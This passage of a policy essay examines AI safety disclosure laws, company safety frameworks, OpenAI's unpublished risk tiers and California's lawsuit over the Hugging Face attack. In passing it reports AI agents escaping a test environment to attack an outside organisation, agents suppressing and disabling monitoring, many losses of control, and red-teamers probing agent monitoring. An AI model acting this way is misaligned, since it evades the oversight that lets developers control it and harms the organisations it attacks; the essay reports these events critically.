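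Anthropic also disclosed its four breaches itself and told the affected organisations. This record is hard to reconcile with a general policy of making bad news difficult to check, but it is compatible with obfuscation in particular places, such as the survey and the factor of 2. In both, a clearer version would have weakened a conclusion about how capable the company's models were, whereas the incident reports mostly described events that were over. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but auditors could test for one by comparing how clearly a company reports past failures and present risks.

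Readers can also learn little about other companies from one company's candid reports. Google confirmed the story only after journalists had it, and a company with no reported incidents may have had none or may not have looked for any.

### The pledges to embed outside evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow its progress. As part of this, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Embedded evaluators would work there over a long period instead of reviewing a finished report.

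After making its pledge, Anthropic announced what access evaluators would have. Jurkovic and colleagues began their October review before that announcement and did not have such access. McCandlish wrote that METR's study of AI-assisted research began well before the pledge and was separate from it. Neither the review nor the study can therefore show whether Anthropic is keeping the pledge.

OpenAI has also opened some of its internal systems to outside evaluators. METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent three weeks trying to defeat the company's monitoring of its own agents and had found several new weaknesses. This work is valuable, but an evaluator embedded in the company for longer could also see whether it fixed those weaknesses.

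Outside review of Anthropic's risk reports also remains largely at the company's discretion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to keep it to its mission, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not.

Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with deep access and many outside auditors with more independence but less access. Embedded evaluators would be better able to catch a misleading survey or an unreported breach. But they might come to depend on the company's goodwill, and the company will have reason to redact more of their evidence as their access deepens. Although METR had far more access for its November study than for its March review, the public could see far less of the evidence behind the November study.

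How much this access indicates about safety depends on its terms, which METR has already improved in one respect. In March, METR said it wanted companies to give up their general veto and keep only the right to redact. By November, it could also tell readers when a redaction had removed evidence its findings depended on.

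## What disclosure laws require and how they change companies' incentives

METR could study Anthropic and OpenAI only because both companies agreed to it, but a government can require developers to disclose information and penalise false disclosures. California has done this since January 2026, with one law on catastrophic risks and another on training data. Such laws give developers a reason to be accurate, but may also discourage precision, because a precise statement is easier to prove wrong.

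### Who has to disclose what

California's law on catastrophic risks, SB 53, covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations, according to National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026). A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

The basic transparency report that all these developers must publish with a new model contains little about safety. According to the law firm ZwillGen, its contents include the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Only developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. A smaller company could therefore release a very capable model without publishing an assessment of its dangers. The largest companies can use their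 system cards as transparency reports, so for them the law mainly adds legal force to a document they already published.

Large developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. They must publish any material change within 30 days and give a reason for it. They choose the thresholds themselves. The legislature stated in the law's opening findings, reproduced by AGORA, that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care". The law's ban on false statements also covers what a company says about its compliance with its framework, as PolicyRisk points out.

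Other information goes only to the government. Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, usually every three months. Incident reports go to the same office, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), another law firm, explains that the state can share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government. The firm's list of what a report must contain includes the date of the incident but not the date the company discovered it, which is when the 15-day deadline starts. An official who receives a report three months after an incident can't tell from those details whether the company missed the deadline.

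The duty to report incidents is also narrower than it sounds. National Law Review gives two examples of a critical safety incident: a loss of control that results in death or bodily injury, and deception by a model that subverts the developer's controls and materially increases catastrophic risk. A break-in that injures nobody may not fit either example, which would explain why the Hugging Face breach did not trigger the duty. The office is due to start publishing anonymised annual summaries of the incidents by January 2027. Because the summaries will be anonymised, a buyer might learn how many incidents occurred but not whether her vendor caused any of them.

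Developers that redact a published document, for security or to protect trade secrets, must explain each redaction and keep the unredacted text for five years. An investigator can later compare the two versions, as METR did with Anthropic's sabotage report. But the comparison can't reveal a test that the company never wrote about.

New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury (Pao, Brien and Quinn, *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, 2026). The law expressly forbids false or misleading statements in these confidential reports. Illinois has also adopted a disclosure law, SB 315, modelled on California's.

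The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and limit systemic risks. Developers can show that they are doing so by following a voluntary code of practice. Signatories give the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model, but publish only summaries, and only as far as these help others to assess or limit the risks. Signatories also promise a "state-of-the-art" framework, which the code defines as one that "goes beyond best practice" (METR, 2025). This is hard for outsiders to check because they would need to know what the industry's best practice was at the time.

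| | California SB 53 (large developers) | New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public text | Safety framework, and a transparency report for each new model | Safety framework, and a transparency report for each new model | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where useful |
| Reports only regulators see | Summaries of risk from internal use, and incident reports | Summaries of risk assessments, and incident reports | Full framework, model reports and incident reports |
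| Usual time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside assessment | Not required, but the developer must disclose how far outsiders took part | None among the duties Pao and colleagues list | Independent testing of the model, with exceptions |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Starts on 1 January 2027 | In use, with fines under the AI Act possible since August 2026 |

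None of these three regimes requires the company-wide audit that Brundage and colleagues recommend. A Californian developer can lawfully report that no outsider took part in its assessments. Signatories to the EU code normally have to let independent evaluators test a model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find qualified evaluators.

### Why a precise claim is riskier

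A developer that discloses more under these laws gives people more to compare with its other statements. If its transparency report differs from what it tells customers or investors, it may be liable under both the AI law and consumer protection or securities law. Pao and colleagues, partners at the law firm Cooley, call this "dual misrepresentation risk". They cite a count of 16 AI-related securities class actions in 2025, up 129% from 2023.

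The main example is a lawsuit against General Motors and its self-driving car company, Cruise. Investors sued in December 2023, after a Cruise car had struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's executives had described its cars as "fully driverless" and said they had "Level 4 autonomy". The company argued that the two phrases meant the same thing, but the court disagreed. It held that the investors could not sue over "fully driverless", because reasonable investors would take it to mean only that nobody sat in the driver's seat. The court let the "Level 4" part of the case proceed because an industry standard defines the term, so it could check the company's claim against that definition.

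The court also compared what Cruise told the public about the accident with what it had to tell regulators. Cruise had publicly suggested that the car stopped on impact, and had not mentioned the dragging. The judge considered this difference enough for investors to argue that the company had knowingly made false statements. The ruling decided only whether the case could continue, so it does not establish that Cruise deceived anyone.

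The same distinction could matter for AI. "Our model poses limited cyber risk" is like "fully driverless", because a court would have trouble saying what result would make it false. "Our model is in Tier 1 for cyber risk" is like "Level 4" if the developer has published a definition of Tier 1. The second claim is much more useful to readers, but also much riskier for the company because it is easier to prove false.

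Pao and colleagues' advice to companies could make disclosures more accurate but also harder to check. They recommend recording the evidence for each claim before making it and using every term in the same sense in all documents, two practices that would help outsiders. But they also call plain, nontechnical language the "safer course" in public statements, because people are less likely to measure it against a legal or industry definition.

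They also suggest looking for words like "all" and "fully", which can turn a general message into a testable claim. Suppose a chief executive plans to say that her company monitors "all our models", when it monitors only the public ones. If the company's lawyer changes the phrase to "our public models", the statement becomes true and readers learn its scope. If he just deletes "all", the statement is safer for the company but no more informative.

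A simple example shows how penalties affect what a company promises. Suppose a developer is considering whether to promise to publish the results of a cyberattack test before every release. The promise would earn it trust worth $200,000 per release. Without extra checks, it would accidentally break the promise on one release in ten, and the state could prove this half the time. Extra checks would cost $100,000 per release and ensure that it always kept the promise. A vague promise to "test appropriately" would earn nothing and carry no legal risk.

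| What the developer does | Net gain per release with a $1 million penalty | Net gain per release with a $10 million penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the specific promise without extra checks | $150,000 | −$300,000 |
| Makes the specific promise and pays for checks | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Makes the vague promise | $0 | $0 |

The developer makes the specific promise under the smaller penalty and sometimes breaks it. The larger penalty leads it to pay for the checks and keep the promise, as legislators would want. But if the checks cost $300,000, the developer would lose $100,000 per release by making and keeping the specific promise, so it would make the vague one instead. A higher penalty therefore makes developers more likely to keep specific promises when the checks are cheap, but may stop them from making such promises when the checks are expensive.

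SB 53's maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation, or at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company large enough to need a framework. That penalty alone seems too small to make such a company write vague disclosures. Lawsuits by investors and customers could cost far more, and the company's own framework would help them prove their case.

There is little evidence so far that these laws have made companies vaguer. xAI replaced its numerical threshold for dishonesty with a general statement five months after SB 53 took effect, so the law could have prompted the change. But one of xAI's models had exceeded the threshold the year before, which embarrassed the company and could also be the reason. OpenAI responded to the law by publishing a new framework with numbered risk tiers, which was more specific on paper.

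Confidential reports could reduce the problem, because a company can give a regulator exact figures without revealing them to its critics. This works only if the regulator can check the figures. Connecticut's SB 5 instead requires large developers to give their officers and directors a quarterly summary of staff members' anonymous reports of catastrophic risk. Pao and colleagues warn that investors could later use these summaries to show that the company had known its public statements were false. The summaries would be unusually good evidence of intent, which outsiders can seldom observe, but this also gives whoever writes them a reason to be vague.

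### Training data and xAI's challenge

California's other law, AB 2013, requires developers to post documentation about the data used to train a generative AI system. It applies to systems released since 2022, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*. The documentation has to cover where the data came from, when the developer collected it, and whether it includes copyrighted or personal information. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all have to publish these summaries, but the law requires only a general description, so accurate summaries from the three might still be hard to tell apart.

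*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* identifies three reasons why such summaries may achieve little. The first is a "specification gap" between a law's goals and what it makes companies disclose. Suppose a developer writes, "We trained the model on public web pages, licensed books and synthetic data, some of which is under copyright." A novelist who wants to know whether the developer used her book learns almost nothing from this. To find out, she would need to be able to submit the book's text and get a yes or no answer, which the paper calls membership access. A researcher looking for bias would need to see samples of the data, or all of it. AB 2013 requires neither kind of access.

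There is also an "enforcement gap", because officials can't easily tell whether a summary is accurate. A model can memorise a passage without reproducing it, so a novelist who fails to get her sentences out of the model has not shown that the developer didn't use them. Questioning a model also can't establish whether people consented to the use of their data, or how much the developer paid the workers who labelled it. The paper suggests that investigations may have to start with complaints from workers or data vendors who know that a summary is wrong.

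Even with access to samples, an auditor would find it much harder to check that a disclosure is complete than to check that it is accurate. Suppose a developer trained its model on 100 datasets and disclosed 60. With samples of those 60, she might confirm that the developer had used every one and find no errors in the disclosure. To discover the other 40, she would have to guess what they were and test for them. The same difficulty applies to a system card's list of safety tests.

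Finally, an "outcome gap" arises if nobody acts on the information. The paper cites a study of 18 disclosure policies, which found that public disclosures often failed or even did harm because the information was poor or companies exploited loopholes. A summary of training data could change a company's behaviour only if customers, authors or regulators had a use for it.

xAI sued California to block AB 2013, arguing that the law violates its right to free speech and threatens its intellectual property, and that consumers don't care about training data. On 4 March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, reasoning that consumers could use information about training data to judge a model's quality and reliability. The refusal does not settle whether the law is constitutional, and xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

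xAI and the law's academic critics thus both doubt that the summaries do much for consumers, but they draw opposite conclusions. xAI wants to avoid publishing a summary, while the critics want disclosures that people can use and verify. A vague requirement weakens California's position in this dispute, because it is harder to justify compelling a company to speak if its readers learn little.

Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026) argue in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* that a victory for xAI would provide a "roadmap" for challenging SB 53 and the laws in New York and Illinois. They filed a brief against xAI that 18 other organisations signed, so they are not neutral. They are probably right that other developers would try the same argument, but a court could strike down a law on training data without deciding that safety disclosures are equally burdensome.

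### The missing risk tiers

California's SB 53 holds OpenAI to rules that the company writes itself. In May 2026, OpenAI published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices meet SB 53 and the EU code. The contents page lists risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), harmful manipulation and loss of control.

The framework commits OpenAI to assessing each new model for all four dangers and giving it a tier from one to three for each (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Each tier has its own safeguards. The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI then released the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing any tiers. The models' system cards don't mention tiers.

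OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" that it had complied with SB 53. It had assessed the models under its older *Preparedness Framework* and rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk, the highest level. The company said this framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages serious risks, while the new one explains how its practices fit legal requirements. OpenAI had described the relationship similarly when it published the new framework.

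This reply explains why the system cards use the older ratings, but not what happened to the tiers. The Midas Project points out that readers cannot convert the older ratings into a full set of tiers, because the *Preparedness Framework* has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI had publicly warned about this danger after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

There are at least two possibilities. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers and kept them private, perhaps in its confidential reports to the EU's AI Office. In that case it may have followed its own framework, and the dispute would be about whether SB 53's duty to summarise the results of risk assessments requires it to publish the tiers. Or it may never have assigned the tiers, which would mean it had broken its framework. The published documents don't show which is true.

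Publishing the tiers would have been easy and safe, because there would be only 12 of them, one for each of four dangers in three releases, and an attacker would learn very little from a number from one to three. If the tiers exist, omitting them therefore meets the definition of obfuscation by effect, because readers cannot check whether OpenAI kept its promise. If they don't exist, the complaint would be that OpenAI failed to do the assessments. Neither possibility shows that anyone meant to hide something, since a company with two overlapping frameworks could simply have left the new one out of its system card template.

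An earlier dispute shows how a company can benefit from ambiguous wording. In February, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its *Preparedness Framework* when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Gallagher argues that OpenAI's classification of the model as a high cyber risk should have triggered safeguards against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed the model could not do. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report released with the model.

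OpenAI may well have intended this meaning from the start. But it clarified the meaning in the same document that announced the release, so outsiders could not have known beforehand which reading to hold it to. If a company's legal duties depend on its own text, it can gain from leaving some of that text ambiguous. A regulator could prevent this by requiring companies to resolve an ambiguity before the release that depends on it.

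### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over its statements about how safely it develops and tests models. The state's two claims rest on laws that are older and more general than SB 53. One forbids unfair competition, which includes misleading the public, and the other lets the state stop a public nuisance. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) describes several assurances that the state considers misleading.

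| What OpenAI assured the public, according to the state | What the state alleges |
|---|---|
| It ran experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight | It ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped the test environment, and learned of the Hugging Face attack days later from the victim |
| It tested models in secure environments that they could not break out of | The environment was flawed and exploitable, and the attack was foreseeable |
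| It monitored its models robustly and used suitable safeguards throughout development | It broke its own internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient |

A court could test some of these assurances more easily than others. "Constant oversight" is fairly specific, and a log of two days with nobody watching would contradict it. "Robust monitoring" is closer to the general statements that Pao and colleagues say courts often dismiss as promotional talk. California may still be able to show that the phrase was misleading, because a statement violates the unfair competition law if it was likely to deceive the public. The state does not have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone, though it alleges that the company knew its models were dangerous.

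OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appears to single out his company over a problem that "every major AI lab" has identified. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he called the company's response to the attack "extensive and transparent". In The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), he said OpenAI had published a technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards.

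Most of this answer concerns what OpenAI did after July, while the state's case depends largely on what OpenAI had said before then. A company can be candid about a failure and still have misled people about the precautions that should have prevented it. The point about other developers is a better objection to suing only OpenAI than a defence of its statements. Four days earlier, four nonprofits had brought a private suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same unfair competition law. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks court orders rather than damages. Whitmer, who wrote in defence of AB 2013, is one of the nonprofits' lawyers.

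The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has told investigators. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed the company in September. The state alleges that OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Pusateri said the company had engaged "constructively" and would continue to do so. If the state's account is right, even an official with subpoena power has had trouble getting information that isn't already public.

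The state's claims also need checking. In its complaint, the state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta's office then described the Hugging Face attack as one of at least 80 "cyber incidents", which sounds more serious. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. An agent ignoring an instruction inside a closed test might count as a loss of control, even if it attacked no one.

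The lawsuit could make developers more careful about reassuring the public, but it could also make them less willing to publish bad news, because the state is using OpenAI's candid disclosures as evidence. According to the Associated Press, Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. He also cites research that the company published a month later, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise.

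This discourages candour less when a subpoena would reveal the same facts, because a company then gains little by keeping them out of its public reports and may look worse when they emerge. Silence is much safer when investigators get only what the company has already published. Besides catching deceptive companies, effective investigations therefore reduce the disadvantage that candid ones face.

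The fines may matter less than the other remedies California is seeking. IBTimes UK reports that the state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. A defendant would have to commit 400 violations to owe $1 million, the most that SB 53 allows for a single violation. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and wants a court to order it to change its practices, either of which could cost the company far more than the fines.

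### How detailed a safety framework should be

These disputes would be easier to resolve if the law specified how much detail a safety framework needs. Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, treat this as one of the main choices California still has to make. They describe SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and publish the evidence for them, while government bodies verify the companies' claims. They favour this approach because AI changes quickly. Legislators who act too soon may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for better evidence may leave the public exposed to serious harm.

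Several people who worked on the report now work for organisations with a stake in its conclusions. The report discloses that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is now at Anthropic and that Dean Ball, a member of its advisory group, is now at OpenAI. Michael Chen has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' confidential reports. All three finished their work on the report before they moved. Their experience is useful, but their new jobs are relevant to judging how far the report would trust companies.

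The state could set a minimum standard that requires a company's framework to list, for each danger, the test the company will run, the result that would trigger action, the action itself and where the company will publish the outcome. The company would still choose the test and the threshold. Under this rule, outsiders could have settled the argument about GPT-5.3-Codex by reading the framework, and OpenAI would have had to say whether it would publish its risk tiers.

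A minimum would also change the calculation in the earlier example. The developer chose a vague promise because it cost nothing, whereas keeping a specific one would have cost $300,000 per release. If the law no longer allowed the vague promise, the developer would lose $100,000 per release by keeping the specific one and $300,000 by neglecting it, so it would pay for the checks. It might instead choose an easier test or a threshold that no model would reach, but outsiders could at least see and criticise that choice, which they can't do with a promise to "test appropriately".

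The main objection to detailed frameworks is that they can lock companies into bad measures, since developers are still learning which tests reveal real danger. SB 53 already lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and a reason. Requiring companies to list each change would make these revisions easier to follow. A detailed framework is then less likely to lock a company in, provided that the company revises it before a release and does not reinterpret it afterwards.

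More detail won't help much unless someone checks whether companies do what they wrote. Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge that California needs more people and organisations able to evaluate models, and better information about serious incidents. But officials could do some checks without testing models. They could compare a company's confidential summaries with its system cards, much as the court compared Cruise's public account with its regulatory record, or compare a redacted passage with the full text the company must keep. They could also follow up reports from employees, whom SB 53 protects from retaliation. In the dispute over the missing risk tiers, the Attorney General could start by asking OpenAI for the 12 tier numbers and the dates it assigned them.
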